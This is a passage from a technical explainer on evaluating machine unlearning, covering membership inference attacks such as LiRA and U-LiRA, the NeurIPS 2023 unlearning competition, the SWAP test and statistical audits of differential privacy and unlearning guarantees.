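1. Choose the forget set, and set aside comparable examples that no model will train on.
2. Train many models on all the data and run the unlearning method on each. Train as many again on the retain set alone.
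3. Run an attack on every forgotten example in every unlearned model.
4. Run the same attack on the retrained models and compare the results.
5. Report the results for the most exposed examples as well as the average.

Every step of the evaluation can make an unlearning method look better than it is. A developer can choose examples that are easy to forget, use a weak attack, aim for the wrong score, or report only an average, which can obscure a few complete failures.

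### The likelihood-ratio attack

The standard strong attack is LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022. It builds a separate test for each example.

Suppose the example is a photograph of a face, and the model's task is to predict the person's age group. The attacker trains *shadow models* (another name for reference models), some with the photograph and some without it, and records the probability p that each one assigns to the correct group. Good models' probabilities cluster just below 1, so the attacker converts each p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads the values into roughly a bell curve. A probability of 95% becomes 2.9, and 99% becomes 4.6. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the values from the models trained on the photograph and another to the values from the rest. Finally, the attacker computes the same value for the target model and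 divides the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second.

If the curves have centres at 5 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1, a target value of 4.5 gives a ratio of 2.7, which is mild evidence that the model trained on the photograph. Requiring a higher ratio for a positive answer reduces false positives.

This test can go badly wrong after unlearning. Suppose an unlearning method typically pushes the photograph's value down to about 1. There, the second curve is about 400 times as high as the first, so LiRA classifies the model as not trained on the photograph. But models that were never trained on it rarely give values as low as 1 either, and an attacker who knows the unlearning method could recognise its effect.

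Hayes and colleagues fixed this with a version called U-LiRA in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024). The attacker runs the unlearning method on the shadow models trained on the photograph and fits the first curve to the results. In the example, the first curve is now centred at 1, and a value of 1 gives a ratio of 7.4 in favour of "unlearned".

### The NeurIPS competition

Triantafillou and colleagues used a related test to score the unlearning competition they ran in 2023 for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The 1,121 teams had to make an age classifier forget some of the people whose faces it had trained on. The forget set was about 2% of the training images and included all of each person's training images. Unlearning could take no more than about a fifth of the time needed for retraining.

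The organisers ran each submission 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained models. For each forgotten photograph, this gave two sets of 512 values on the scale LiRA uses. The organisers tried many simple rules for telling the two sets apart, rather than fitting curves to them. They turned each rule's error rates into an ε with the formula from the previous section and kept the largest ε for each photograph.

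Some of the rules use a single threshold. Others use two, and give one answer for values between them and the other for values outside. Two-threshold rules help when an unlearning method leaves values with the right average but too little spread. For two bell curves with the same centre, the best two-threshold rule has exactly twice the advantage of the best single-threshold rule.

The number of models limits what such an estimate can show. With 512 models of each kind, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/512, so the largest finite ε is ln 511, or about 6.2. The organisers set ε to infinity when a rule makes no errors, and discard rules with only one error rate of zero. Chance can also produce an apparent trace. If four unlearned models and one retrained model happen to fall beyond one of the many thresholds, ε is ln 4, about 1.4, even when the two distributions are identical. These values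 are therefore estimates, and turning them into lower bounds requires further statistical analysis.

To rank the submissions, the organisers gave each photograph points that halve with every increase of 0.5 in ε, and averaged the points over the forget set. They then reduced the score of any method whose models were less accurate on the retain set or on test images than retrained models.

The average penalises complete failures only lightly. A method that forgot 90% of the photographs perfectly and left the other 10% fully exposed would get about 90% of the available points. A method that gave every photograph an ε of 0.7 would get only half, even though that ε (with δ = 0) limits any attack to about 67% accuracy. People who ask for deletion might reasonably prefer the second method. Triantafillou and colleagues considered scoring each method by its worst photograph, but this hardly separated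 the methods because many were about equally bad in the worst case. That may be the competition's most important result for anyone who needs a guarantee for every person.

Several of the top entries beat the existing methods on the organisers' own score. The entry with the best forgetting score reset 99% of the network's weights before training it again on the retain set, and it also lost the most points for accuracy. The difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set is a very common measure and takes little compute, but it was a poor guide to forgetting, because methods with similar differences had very different forgetting scores.

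The competition entries beat existing methods less reliably on other data. On a collection of handwritten characters, only some of them still did so after light tuning, and for one entry the organisers found no settings that worked well. The teams had also developed their methods to raise this particular score, so the organisers tuned the existing methods on the same score to make the comparison fairer.

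The most careful version of the analysis repeats everything 20 times, each time with 1,024 new original models and 1,024 new retrained ones, for a total of about 41,000 full training runs. Most of the versions that reuse models to save computation gave the same ranking. The exception, which the organisers had used in the competition itself, took the least computation. It started every unlearning run from a single original model and underrated one of the entries. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that approximate unlearning is pointless if each use requires a test that takes far more computation than retraining. One such test could serve for many deletions, but only if a method performs about as well on new forget sets as on the one tested.

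### Why 50% is the wrong target

Many evaluators use a simpler test. They attack a single unlearned model, measure how accurately the attack separates forgotten examples from test examples, and treat 50% accuracy as success, although the attack may not score 50% even on a perfectly retrained model.

In the competition data, the retrained models classified 85.6% of the forget set correctly. The original model classified 96.4% of the test set correctly, and the retrained models probably did about as well on it. The forget set contained only two of the ten age groups, so it differed from the test set for reasons unrelated to training. An attack that treats a correct prediction as a sign that the model was trained on the example would therefore be right less than half the time on a retrained model. To raise the attack's accuracy to 50%, an unlearning method would have to leave some of the forget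 set's influence in place.

A method can also forget too much. Many methods are designed to raise the model's loss (its measured error) on the forget set, and can push it far above the loss of a model that never saw those examples. Earlier work cited by Triantafillou and colleagues calls this the *Streisand effect*, because trying to hide an example makes it more noticeable. An attack that looks for unusually low losses may then be right only 40% of the time. Anyone who reverses its answers will be right 60% of the time, so this result is worse for the method than 50%, even though it looks better.

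### Swapping the forget set and the test set

Tu and colleagues address the first problem by swapping examples between the forget set and the test set. Their *unlearning sample inference game* starts by randomly dividing a dataset into a retain set, a forget set and a test set of the same size as the forget set. The developer trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set. The attacker receives the unlearned model and examples that all come from either the forget set or the test set, and has to identify which set they came from.

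Each possible split of the data gives a difference between the rates at which the attacker answers "forgotten" in the two cases. The attacker's advantage is the absolute value of the average of these differences. *Unlearning quality* is 1 minus the advantage of the best attacker.

No attacker has any advantage against retraining. Every split is paired with another that swaps the forget and test sets. Both have the same retain set, so retraining gives the same distribution of models. Any gain an attacker makes on one split because certain examples look familiar is therefore cancelled by an equal loss on the other.

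Nobody can run every split of a real dataset, so the practical version, the *SWAP test*, uses one split and its mirror image. Tu and colleagues illustrate it with six examples, A to F. On a retrained model, an attack gives them membership scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. It answers "forgotten" at 0.5 or above, so it picks A, E and F. Now take two imperfect unlearning methods, one that adds 0.1 to the score of every example it has to forget and one that adds 0.2:

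| | Attack accuracy when A, B and C are the forget set | Attack accuracy when D, E and F are the forget set | Advantage in the SWAP test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 2/6 | 4/6 | 0 |
| Method that adds 0.1 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 |
| Method that adds 0.2 | 4/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |

In the middle row, when the method has to forget A, B and C, the score of B rises to 0.5. The attack then picks two of the three forgotten examples (A and B) and two of the three test examples (E and F), so the difference is zero. When the method has to forget D, E and F, the attack picks two forgotten examples (E and F) and one test example (A), so the difference is 1/3. The average of the two differences is 1/6.

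With A, B and C as the forget set, the attack has the supposedly ideal accuracy of 50% on the method that adds 0.1, but 33% on retraining. Subtracting the attack's accuracy on a retrained model doesn't solve the problem, because with D, E and F as the forget set the attack is equally accurate on all three methods. Over the two splits together, its accuracy on retrained models is exactly 50%, so 50% is the right target for a swapped pair but not for a single split.

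The forget set in each split has to be the test set in the other. For almost any two random splits, Tu and colleagues construct an attacker that ignores the model, looks up which examples are in both forget sets or both test sets, and wins every time, even against retraining.

The SWAP test can also miss a failure if the attack is fixed. Suppose a method adds 0.2 to the scores of A, B and C when forgetting them, but pushes D, E and F well below 0.5 when forgetting those. The differences are then +1/3 and −1/3, so the advantage is zero, the same as for retraining. An attacker who knew which examples the method forgets too much could still exploit the difference. The full definition allows for such attackers, but a test with a few standard attacks may not include one.

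### The CIFAR-10 results and the theorem

Tu and colleagues ran the SWAP test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using four standard attacks and a forget set of one tenth of the training data. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, retraining scored 0.993 and models that had unlearned nothing scored 0.587, so the useful range is about 0.59 to 0.99. The best approximate method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which weakens the weights that matter most for the forget set, scored 0.888, about three quarters of the way up that range. Two methods that change only the network's last layer scored 0.574 and 0.576, no better than leaving the model unchanged.

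Tu and colleagues also report plain AUC, which makes SSD, the best method, look worse than doing nothing. The AUC is 0.62 with no unlearning and 0.76 after SSD. An AUC of 0.76 implies that some threshold has an advantage of at least 30 percentage points, while the advantage measured in the SWAP test was 11 points. A built-in difference between the forget set and the test set is unlikely to explain the high AUC, since the AUC on retrained models was 0.51. SSD may leave a trace that the attacks in the SWAP test did not use.

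The previous section mentioned the ceiling that the paper proves for this game under (ε, δ)-unlearning. The full theorem is:

advantage ≤ 2(1 − (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)).

To check the theorem, Tu and colleagues trained models with differential privacy, which gives an unlearning guarantee for any single training example even if nobody runs an unlearning method. They set δ to 0.00001 and ε to 50, 150 and 600. Without any unlearning, quality fell from 0.972 to 0.960 and then 0.932 as ε rose, and was 0.587 without differential privacy. They take these results as validation of the theorem.

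However, the experiments can't test the bound, because an advantage can never exceed 1. With δ close to zero, the right-hand side reaches 1 at ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, so the theorem doesn't restrict the advantage at any larger ε. At ε = 1 the bound is still 0.92, and a bound of 0.1 requires an ε of about 0.1. At ε = 50 the right-hand side is almost 2. The guarantee from differential privacy also weakens when many examples are removed at once, and here the forget set was a tenth of the training data. The experiments do show that models trained with stronger privacy protection tend to score better on this measure.

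### Vulnerable examples

Tu and colleagues choose the forget set at random, as most evaluations do. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) show how much that choice matters in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*. They used LiRA to find 600 CIFAR-10 images that ordinary models memorise strongly and 600 that those models hardly memorise. They then tested four unlearning methods with their own attack, RULI.

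ℓ1-sparse unlearning removes the smallest weights from the network and fine-tunes the rest on the retain set. Scrub trains the model to move away from its original predictions on the forget set while keeping them on the retain set. GA+ raises the loss on the forget set and then fine-tunes on the retain set, while NegGrad+ does both at once.

| Method | Random images: AUC | Random images: TPR at 1% FPR | Vulnerable images: AUC | Vulnerable images: TPR at 1% FPR |
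|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse | 0.45 | 1% | 0.57 | 1.9% |
| Scrub | 0.52 | 3% | 0.74 | 8.5% |
| GA+ | 0.56 | 7% | 0.76 | 22.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.52 | 4% | 0.78 | 18.5% |

Scrub and NegGrad+ look close to perfect when the attack is tested on random images, but on vulnerable images it identifies several times as many forgotten examples at the same false positive rate. In these tests, the forget set mixed strongly and weakly memorised images. When Scrub and GA+ had to forget only vulnerable images, the attack's AUC was much lower, at 0.57 and 0.61. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that the methods average their updates over batches of images, so the images that are easy to forget dilute the changes needed to forget the hard ones. Real deletion requests would presumably be mixed as well.

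The figures in the table come from single runs. In an experiment with ten runs, Naderloui and colleagues separated the effect of the attack from the effect of the images. They first tested their own implementation of U-LiRA against Scrub on random images from one class, as Hayes and colleagues had done, and got a true positive rate of 1.1% at a 1% false positive rate. Switching to RULI raised it only to 1.7%, while keeping U-LiRA but switching to vulnerable images raised it to 8.6%. Changing both gave 11.8%, so most of the improvement came from testing vulnerable images.

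The choice of attack makes a clearer difference in another comparison, which used a vision transformer (a newer type of image model) after unlearning with Scrub. On the same vulnerable images, an attack that applies one rule to all examples had a true positive rate of 1.0%, while RULI, which fits a separate test to each example, had 10.9%. The exact figures are uncertain because the experiment had only 250 never-seen images, so a false positive rate of 1% means two or three false alarms.

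RULI also makes two comparisons, while U-LiRA makes one. Both compare models that have unlearned an example with retrained models, which RULI uses to measure how closely unlearning imitates retraining. But retrained models are the wrong comparison for an attacker who only wants to know whether the example was in the training set, because unlearning changes a model's predictions even on examples it wasn't trained on. For that attacker, RULI compares models that have unlearned the example with models that were never trained on it but have unlearned other data. The previous section described a similar choice between reference models in formal guarantees.

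An unlearned model can reveal little about which examples were in its training set and still differ greatly from a retrained model. After ℓ1-sparse unlearning, the membership attack on vulnerable images was right 54% of the time, with a true positive rate of 1.4% at a 1% false positive rate. The test that compares unlearned with retrained models was right 81% of the time, with a true positive rate of 23% at the same false positive rate. With δ = 0, those two rates give an ε of about 3.1, before allowing for sampling error.

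Unlearning can reduce a model's accuracy on data that nobody asked to delete. On vulnerable images in the retain set, retrained models were right 96% of the time and models after ℓ1-sparse unlearning only 45%, although the unlearned models were still 95% accurate on the whole retain set. A method can therefore do well against membership attacks partly by forgetting unusual examples in general.

### When a failed attack is not evidence of forgetting

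Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, object to membership attacks on more general grounds. An ordinary attack is trained to distinguish training examples from examples a model has never seen. The tester then applies it to examples that a model trained on and later unlearned, which may resemble neither group. If the attack classifies these as "not in the training set", it may be misclassifying a kind of example it was never trained to recognise.

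The objection is sound for attacks of that type, and the invented photograph whose value fell to 1 is an example. It is weaker against U-LiRA and RULI, which learn from unlearned examples. Sun and colleagues also claim to prove that the problem is unavoidable, but their theorem only gives an upper limit on the attack's error. That limit rises as the unlearned examples become less like the attack's training data, which allows more errors but doesn't show that any will happen. The term in the limit that accounts for this difference stays above zero even when unlearned examples look exactly like never-seen ones, because the attack's training data always include members too.

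Statistical Membership Inference (SMI) evaluates the whole forget set at once and needs no shadow models. It extracts numerical features from the model for three groups: training examples, never-seen examples and unlearned examples. It then assumes that the unlearned group is a mixture of the other two and estimates the share ρ that resembles never-seen examples. If a feature averages 10 for training examples, 4 for never-seen examples and 5.2 for unlearned ones, then ρ = (10 − 5.2)/(10 − 4) = 80%. This example uses the average of one feature, but SMI compares how the features vary together, and a second version, SMI-M, compares the distributions more flexibly.

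The mixture assumption conflicts with the objection that motivates it. If unlearned examples can differ from both other groups, a mixture of those groups can't describe them. Suppose a method forgets too much and pushes the average of the feature down to −2. The same calculation gives ρ = 200%. SMI restricts ρ to between 0 and 100%, so it would give 100%, meaning complete forgetting. Sun and colleagues find the same mistake in membership attacks.

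They acknowledge in an appendix that the assumption "does not always hold". When they faked unlearning with adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead the model), the estimate of ρ was far above 10, or 1,000%. They suggest that such an abnormal value can serve as a warning, but this works only if the tester removes the restriction and looks at the raw value. They also argue that the mixture fits real data fairly well, because the remaining error is around 0.1 after they normalise the features. It is hard to tell whether 0.1 is small without knowing what error a bad fit would give.

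The accuracy test for SMI is also one-sided, because Sun and colleagues checked the estimates only on retrained models, for which the right answer is always 100%. SMI-M gave between 90% and 94% in the reported settings, and LiRA, scored by the share of forgotten examples it called non-members, gave between 84% and 90%. A procedure that always answered 100% would have scored perfectly. Showing that SMI can measure partial forgetting would require models that retain a known share of the examples. The paper reports estimates for approximate methods, such as 76% for Scrub and 63% for plain fine-tuning on one set of images, but gives no true values to compare them with.

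Even if those estimates are right, they describe the forget set as a whole. Sun and colleagues find that SMI needs about 20 forgotten examples per class to give stable results, and they concede that it is weaker than membership attacks on a single example. If a method left one patient in a hundred fully exposed, ρ would fall by about one percentage point, much less than SMI-M's existing error of six to ten points on retrained models.

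## Testing a claimed guarantee with statistics

The ε values from the NeurIPS competition do not account for chance. To challenge a published guarantee, a tester needs a statement that does, such as "ε is at least 2, with 95% confidence". An *audit* is an experiment that uses attacks to produce such a statement. Researchers first built audits for differential privacy, where the attack tries to tell whether one particular example was in the training data. The same statistics apply when the attack tries to tell unlearned models from retrained ones.

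### From counting errors to a bound on ε

Suppose a tester produces 1,000 unlearned models and 1,000 retrained ones, runs an attack that labels each model as unlearned or retrained, and counts the false positives and false negatives. The true error rates could be higher than the observed ones, so the tester calculates a 97.5% *Clopper–Pearson upper limit* for each. This limit is the error rate at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing so few errors. Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so there is at least a 95% chance that both hold.

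The last step is to replace the observed rates in the earlier formula for ε with the two limits. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses this step for differential privacy.

If the attack makes no errors at all, the limit p for each rate solves (1 − p)^1000 = 0.025, so p is 0.37%. With δ = 0, the formula then gives a lower bound on ε of ln((1 − 0.0037)/0.0037), or about 5.6. No outcome of this experiment can give a higher number, even if the "unlearning" method simply returns the original model. The ceiling rises slowly with the number of models:

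| Models of each kind | Highest lower bound on ε that the audit can report |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 100,000 | 10.2 |

Real attacks make errors, and allowing for chance can then make the lower bound on ε much smaller. In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues attacked image classifiers 1,000 times and got a true positive rate of 1.7% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. Those rates alone would put the bound at ln(1.7/0.2), or about 2.1, but using confidence limits for the rates lowers it to 0.31.

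Suppose an attack guesses correctly in 5,050 of 10,000 trials, where a fair coin decides each time whether it gets an unlearned or a retrained model. The tester can then be 95% confident that this attack's accuracy is below about 51.3%. The corresponding lower limit is just under 50%, so the result is consistent with guessing and gives no positive lower bound on ε. If no possible attack could exceed 51.3% accuracy, the method would satisfy (0, 0.026)-unlearning. But the experiment tests only one attack, and another million trials would measure that attack more precisely without limiting the accuracy of others.

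The confidence level accounts only for random variation in the trials. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) stresses that the lower bound needs no assumptions about the model or the data. This makes the bound well suited to disproving claims.

### An audit that found a bug

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited the public code for a training method claimed to be differentially private with ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001. They trained 100,000 models on a standard set of handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled image. They guessed that a model had trained on the image whenever its loss on that image was below a threshold. They made this guess for 4,922 of the models that had trained on the image and 174 of those that had not.

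With more than 99.99999% confidence, the true positive rate is at least 4.49% and the false positive rate is at most 0.274%. So ε is at least ln((0.04491 − 0.00001)/0.00274), or 2.79, which is more than ten times the claimed value. The guarantee failed because a mistake in the code made the added noise too small by a factor of the batch size. Tramèr and colleagues note that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

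The accuracy of this attack was only 52.4%. A valid guarantee of ε = 0.21 permits accuracy up to 55.2%, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed the bug. The two error rates expose the bug because the attack rarely outputs "trained on the image" but is usually right when it does.

Tramèr and colleagues trained about 28,000 other models to pick the image and the threshold, then discarded those models. If they had chosen the best threshold on the same models that they counted, they would have picked up chance patterns as well as real ones. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) describes a protocol for testing several thresholds at once. The protocol also chooses the thresholds on separate runs, then divides the permitted error probability among all the thresholds and both kinds of error. With 100 thresholds, this division lowers the ceiling for 1,000 models of each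 kind from 5.6 to 4.8.

Some audits skip these precautions. In *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, Gu, He and Chen (2025) trained 500 models on random halves of the data, so about 250 had trained on any given example. For each example, they looked for the threshold with the highest ratio of true to false positives and compared this ratio with the promised ε, without computing confidence limits. They found that unlearning pushed some retained examples past an ε of 2. But if eight models trained with the example and one trained without it fall beyond some threshold, the logarithm of the ratio is 2.1, while the Clopper–Pearson limits give a lower bound of zero. Some of the reported violations may therefore be due to chance.

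An auditor can also get a higher lower bound from the same counts by assuming a shape for the trade-off curve. If the curve is Gaussian, one pair of error rates determines all of it, and *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) uses this to obtain much tighter bounds. With no errors in 1,000 trials of each kind, the assumption raises the lower bound from 5.6 to more than 30 at δ = 0.00001. The assumption is justified for an algorithm known to have a Gaussian curve, but Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that it can fail for others, and that several well-known audits with nearly tight results relied on it.

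### An auditor for unlearning

The audits above get one answer from each trained model. In July 2026 Sarmasarkar and colleagues published an auditor for unlearning that can get thousands. Each run has four steps:

1. Divide the candidate forget data into m batches, choose half of them at random, and train a model on the chosen batches and the retain set.
2. Run the unlearning method to remove the chosen batches.
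3. Have an attack examine the unlearned model. It marks r/2 batches as "trained on, then forgotten" and r/2 as "never used", and abstains on the rest.
4. Count the correct marks. This is the *overlap score*, which averages r/2 for an attack that guesses.

Suppose the tester has six batches and trains on batches 1, 3 and 6. The attack marks batches 1 and 2 as forgotten and batches 4 and 5 as never used, and abstains on 3 and 6. It is wrong only about batch 2, so its overlap score is 3 out of 4.

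The attacker can abstain on batches it is unsure about. It makes its decisions using a version of LiRA fitted on separate calibration runs. When there are only a few batches, it instead compares every possible half of them and picks the one that best fits the model. The attacker knows the model's starting weights and the order of the training data, but not the random noise that the method adds. This makes the attacker stronger than usual, but the guarantees of the certified methods in the study still hold against it.

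To turn scores into a bound on ε, Sarmasarkar and colleagues compare two choices of batches. Under (ε, 0)-unlearning, the two resulting unlearned models are each within ε of the same retrained model, so they can be up to 2ε apart, as in the game of Tu and colleagues. This makes the attack's marks *locally differentially private* with parameter 2ε, which means no set of marks is more than e^(2ε) times as likely under one choice of batches as under another.

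There are 20 ways to choose three of six batches. An attack that must identify the chosen three succeeds 5% of the time by guessing, and at most e^(2ε)/(e^(2ε) + 19) of the time under the guarantee, which is 28% for ε = 1. The auditor finds the smallest value of 2ε consistent with the observed scores at 95% confidence, then halves it to get a lower bound on ε.

This argument works only for δ = 0. Passing through the retrained model multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε, and the conversion multiplies it again by the number of possible sets of marks. With 4,500 batches that number has about 2,000 digits, so any realistic δ makes the limit useless. Many certified methods add Gaussian noise, whose tails rule out a finite ε at δ = 0 unless the models already agreed before the noise was added. Strictly speaking, the audit therefore tests a stronger claim than those methods make.

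Both the factor of two and the restriction on δ look avoidable. The retrained model is the same whichever batches the tester chose, so an attack on it can only guess. For any score v fixed in advance, the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning then gives

Pr[score ≥ v] ≤ e^ε · Pr[score ≥ v by guessing] + δ.

Testing this inequality directly would roughly double the largest bounds in the paper, and would let them count against guarantees with an ordinary δ.

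### What the auditor found

Sarmasarkar and colleagues first audited methods that have no guarantee for the networks in question. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and text from Shakespeare's plays. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the forget set, and the alternating method mixes such steps with ordinary training on the retain set. These are the lower bounds on ε:

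| Method | CIFAR-100, random forget set | CIFAR-100, forget set from mostly separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Alternating ascent and descent | about 100 | 0 | 13.15 |

The Hessian-based method uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how far the forget set moved the weights, and then adds noise. According to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, the proof of its guarantee assumes a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, and a neural network's loss is not convex. The result of 142.5 shows that the guarantee does not carry over to this network, but it doesn't contradict the proof. Adding more noise lowers both the bound and the model's accuracy. With five times as much noise, the bound was 28.5 and test accuracy fell from 51% to 42%. With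 ten times as much, the bound was 0.20 and accuracy was 19%.

The table also shows that a result on one dataset predicts little about results on another. Gradient ascent looks nearly perfect on Shakespeare but terrible on photographs. The alternating method scores 0 or about 100 on the same photographs with the same settings, depending on how the tester picks the forget set.

On CIFAR-100, the attack marked 3,000 images in each run, and by the paper's formula a bound of 80 corresponds to getting about 66% of them right. The bound therefore does not mean that every forgotten image is completely exposed, even though e^80 is a 35-digit number. The same accuracy on a single pair of images would give a bound of only 0.33. The bound is much larger here because ε concerns the removal of 2,250 images at once, and getting 66% of 3,000 guesses right by luck is extremely unlikely. An ε for a large group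 is therefore not comparable with an ε for one person's record.

Certified methods had much smaller lower bounds. Model clipping, which limits the size of the weights and adds noise at each step, had a bound of about 0 at every setting, including one with a nominal ε of 100,000. Rewind-to-delete, which returns to an earlier checkpoint and retrains from there, also had small bounds. Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe this as a sharp separation between certified and uncertified methods.

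Part of the separation between model clipping and the uncertified methods comes from the test. For model clipping, the researchers used six batches of 750 images and 100 runs. With that setup, even an attack that made no mistakes could give a bound of at most about 3.2, so the audit could not have contradicted a guarantee of 10, let alone 100,000. For the uncertified methods, they used 4,500 batches of one image each. Batch size made a large difference for gradient ascent, where the bound reached 90 with single images at the best number of marks but never exceeded 1.3 with batches of 500. That experiment had fewer runs than the one on model clipping and used the batch-by-batch attack, so the two are not exactly comparable. Still, it suggests that using large batches throughout would have given a comparison closer to 0 with 1.3 than to 0 with 80.

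Two other details make the low readings harder to interpret. For model clipping with a nominal ε of 100,000, the proof requires 4,041 noisy steps, but the audit already read 0 after the first one. Either that step had hidden everything or the attack was too weak to find what was left. The proof for rewind-to-delete requires each training step to use the whole dataset, and the model the researchers trained this way had an accuracy of only about 4%, so it had learned little that unlearning would need to remove.

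### How much slack is in the audit

Sarmasarkar and colleagues studied convex problems to find out whether such low readings come from good forgetting or from a weak audit. These problems are simple enough to analyse, and the researchers could place the forget data where it would move the model as far as possible. They gave the attack direct access to the model's weights. They also used the same δ in the audit as in the guarantee, because the definition for these methods compares two outputs of the same procedure directly, without going through a third model.

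| Nominal ε | Newton update with noise, cubic loss | Noise added to the weights, linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 1.45 |
| 50 | 1.47 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 10.2 (ceiling) |
| 800 | 10.2 (ceiling) | not reported |

The bounds are much closer to the nominal values than they were for neural networks, but still well below them. Some of the gap exists because the guarantees are conservative. The Newton method adds enough noise to cover the worst case its theory allows, but the actual error in the cubic example was at most 22% of that worst case. With a logistic loss, the error was 0.003% of the worst case, and the audit detected nothing. On such data, the method hides the deletion better than its ε implies.

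The rest of the gap comes from the audit. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also applied their new conversion, with two batches and δ = 0, to the same two mechanisms. For linear regression with a nominal ε of 5, it gave 0.45, while the Clopper–Pearson method gave 1.45. For the Newton update, it gave 0.014 instead of 0.29. The attack could also be better. It always picks the more likely of two explanations, which maximises accuracy, but a rule that answers "unlearned" only when nearly certain can support a higher ε, as the audit of the handwritten digits showed.

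The confidence statement for these convex cases is also weaker than it appears. The researchers trained 50 models of each kind, fitted a bell curve to each group, and drew 200,000 test points from the fitted curves. The confidence limits account for chance in the 200,000 draws but not for errors from fitting each curve to only 50 models.

### Why a low bound certifies nothing

If an audit shows that ε is at least 2.79, a claimed upper bound of 0.21 is false. If it shows only that ε is at least 0.1, the claim may be true, or the audit may have missed a violation because the attack was too weak or there were too few runs.

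Nasr and colleagues got a lower bound of 0.31 for models whose proved upper limit was 4, so either the proof was too pessimistic or the attack was too weak. They then gave the attacker more power, in the end letting it choose the dataset, tamper with the training updates and see every intermediate model. With all of these powers, the lower bound matched the proved limit, which showed that the low bound had come from a weak attack. Real attackers, however, would often be as restricted as the one that produced the 0.31.

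A developer can also produce low audit results on purpose. Modi and colleagues modified a differentially private training method so that it regularly drops the examples with the most unusual effect on the model, which are the kind auditors usually test with. Audits of the modified method with these usual test examples gave lower bounds close to 0, while the proved upper limit stayed the same. Modi and colleagues accept that either the method may really be more private than the theory predicts, or existing audits may have a blind spot. They state that a low bound does not guarantee protection against all attacks.

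Better attacks would help, but they cannot remove the asymmetry, because any finite number of runs can miss a sufficiently rare failure. If a vendor's software returns the original model once in 10,000 runs and a properly retrained one otherwise, an audit with 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of never seeing the failure. Yet no finite ε can hold at δ = 0, just as with the vendor whose software failed one time in ten.

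Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, prove that a tester who can only run an unknown algorithm and look at its outputs cannot verify a guarantee with δ = 0, however many runs they use. Verification is possible when δ is positive, but they estimate that it takes about 1/δ² runs per dataset, even for a relaxed guarantee that may fail on unlikely datasets. For δ = 0.00001, that is about ten billion trained models. They also prove that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it, because the number of runs needed to verify a guarantee is also enough to tell some pair of neighbouring datasets apart for any algorithm that clearly violates it. A strong guarantee makes neighbouring datasets very difficult to tell apart, so it is also very difficult to check.

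Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy*, show that nobody can estimate ε reliably without any knowledge of the output distributions, but that it becomes possible if the distributions are smooth enough to exclude rare spikes. The tester then has to trust whoever vouches for the smoothness. If the estimate contradicts the provider's ε, the provider was wrong about either ε or the smoothness. Agreement doesn't prove that both claims are true, because a false claim about smoothness may have skewed the estimate.

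### An audit tests the algorithm

Every audit described here requires training models repeatedly. For CIFAR-100, one round of training and unlearning took Sarmasarkar and colleagues 45 minutes to an hour on one graphics card, and all the experiments together took about two weeks. Their network was tiny by current standards. Tramèr and colleagues could train over 250,000 models in 50 hours only because their models were even smaller. For a model that costs millions to train, even the 20 runs that give a ceiling of 0.8 would be too expensive, so a tester would have to audit a smaller version and assume that the unlearning method works equally well on the large one.

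Testing many batches at once reduces the computation needed, and the formulas of Sarmasarkar and colleagues remain valid for a single run. But the tester must decide at random, before training, which batches to include. A hospital that asks a company to remove one patient's records cannot make that random choice afterwards, because the company has already trained on all of them. Even a single-run audit would only bound the ε of the company's procedure, and the hospital would still have to find out whether the company used that procedure on the model it now serves.

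## Guarantees that come from the unlearning algorithm

An audit can disprove a guarantee but cannot establish one. A proof can establish one by showing, from the steps of the unlearning algorithm, that unlearned and retrained models have nearly the same distribution. No attack can then reliably tell them apart, so the proof does not need to list attacks.

### Retraining all or part of the model

Full retraining on the retain set needs almost no proof, since it produces the reference distribution. Sharded training, or SISA, gives the same guarantee with less computation, because each record influences only the sub-model trained on its shard. In the full version, the provider adds each shard's data to training in slices and saves a checkpoint before each slice. After a deletion, the provider resumes training from the last checkpoint saved before the deleted record was added.

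With 20 equal shards, one deletion takes at most a twentieth of the computation of a full training run. The savings shrink as requests accumulate. If requests fall on shards at random, ten of them affect about 40% of the shards on average, and a hundred affect more than 99%. Using more shards reduces the share affected but leaves each sub-model with less data. Sarmasarkar and colleagues consider exact unlearning largely impractical at scale, because existing schemes either work only for simple models or give up accuracy to reduce the computation needed for deletion.

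### A distance, and enough noise to hide it

Most approximate guarantees have two parts: a proof that the unlearned weights lie within some distance of the retrained weights, and random noise that hides the remaining difference.

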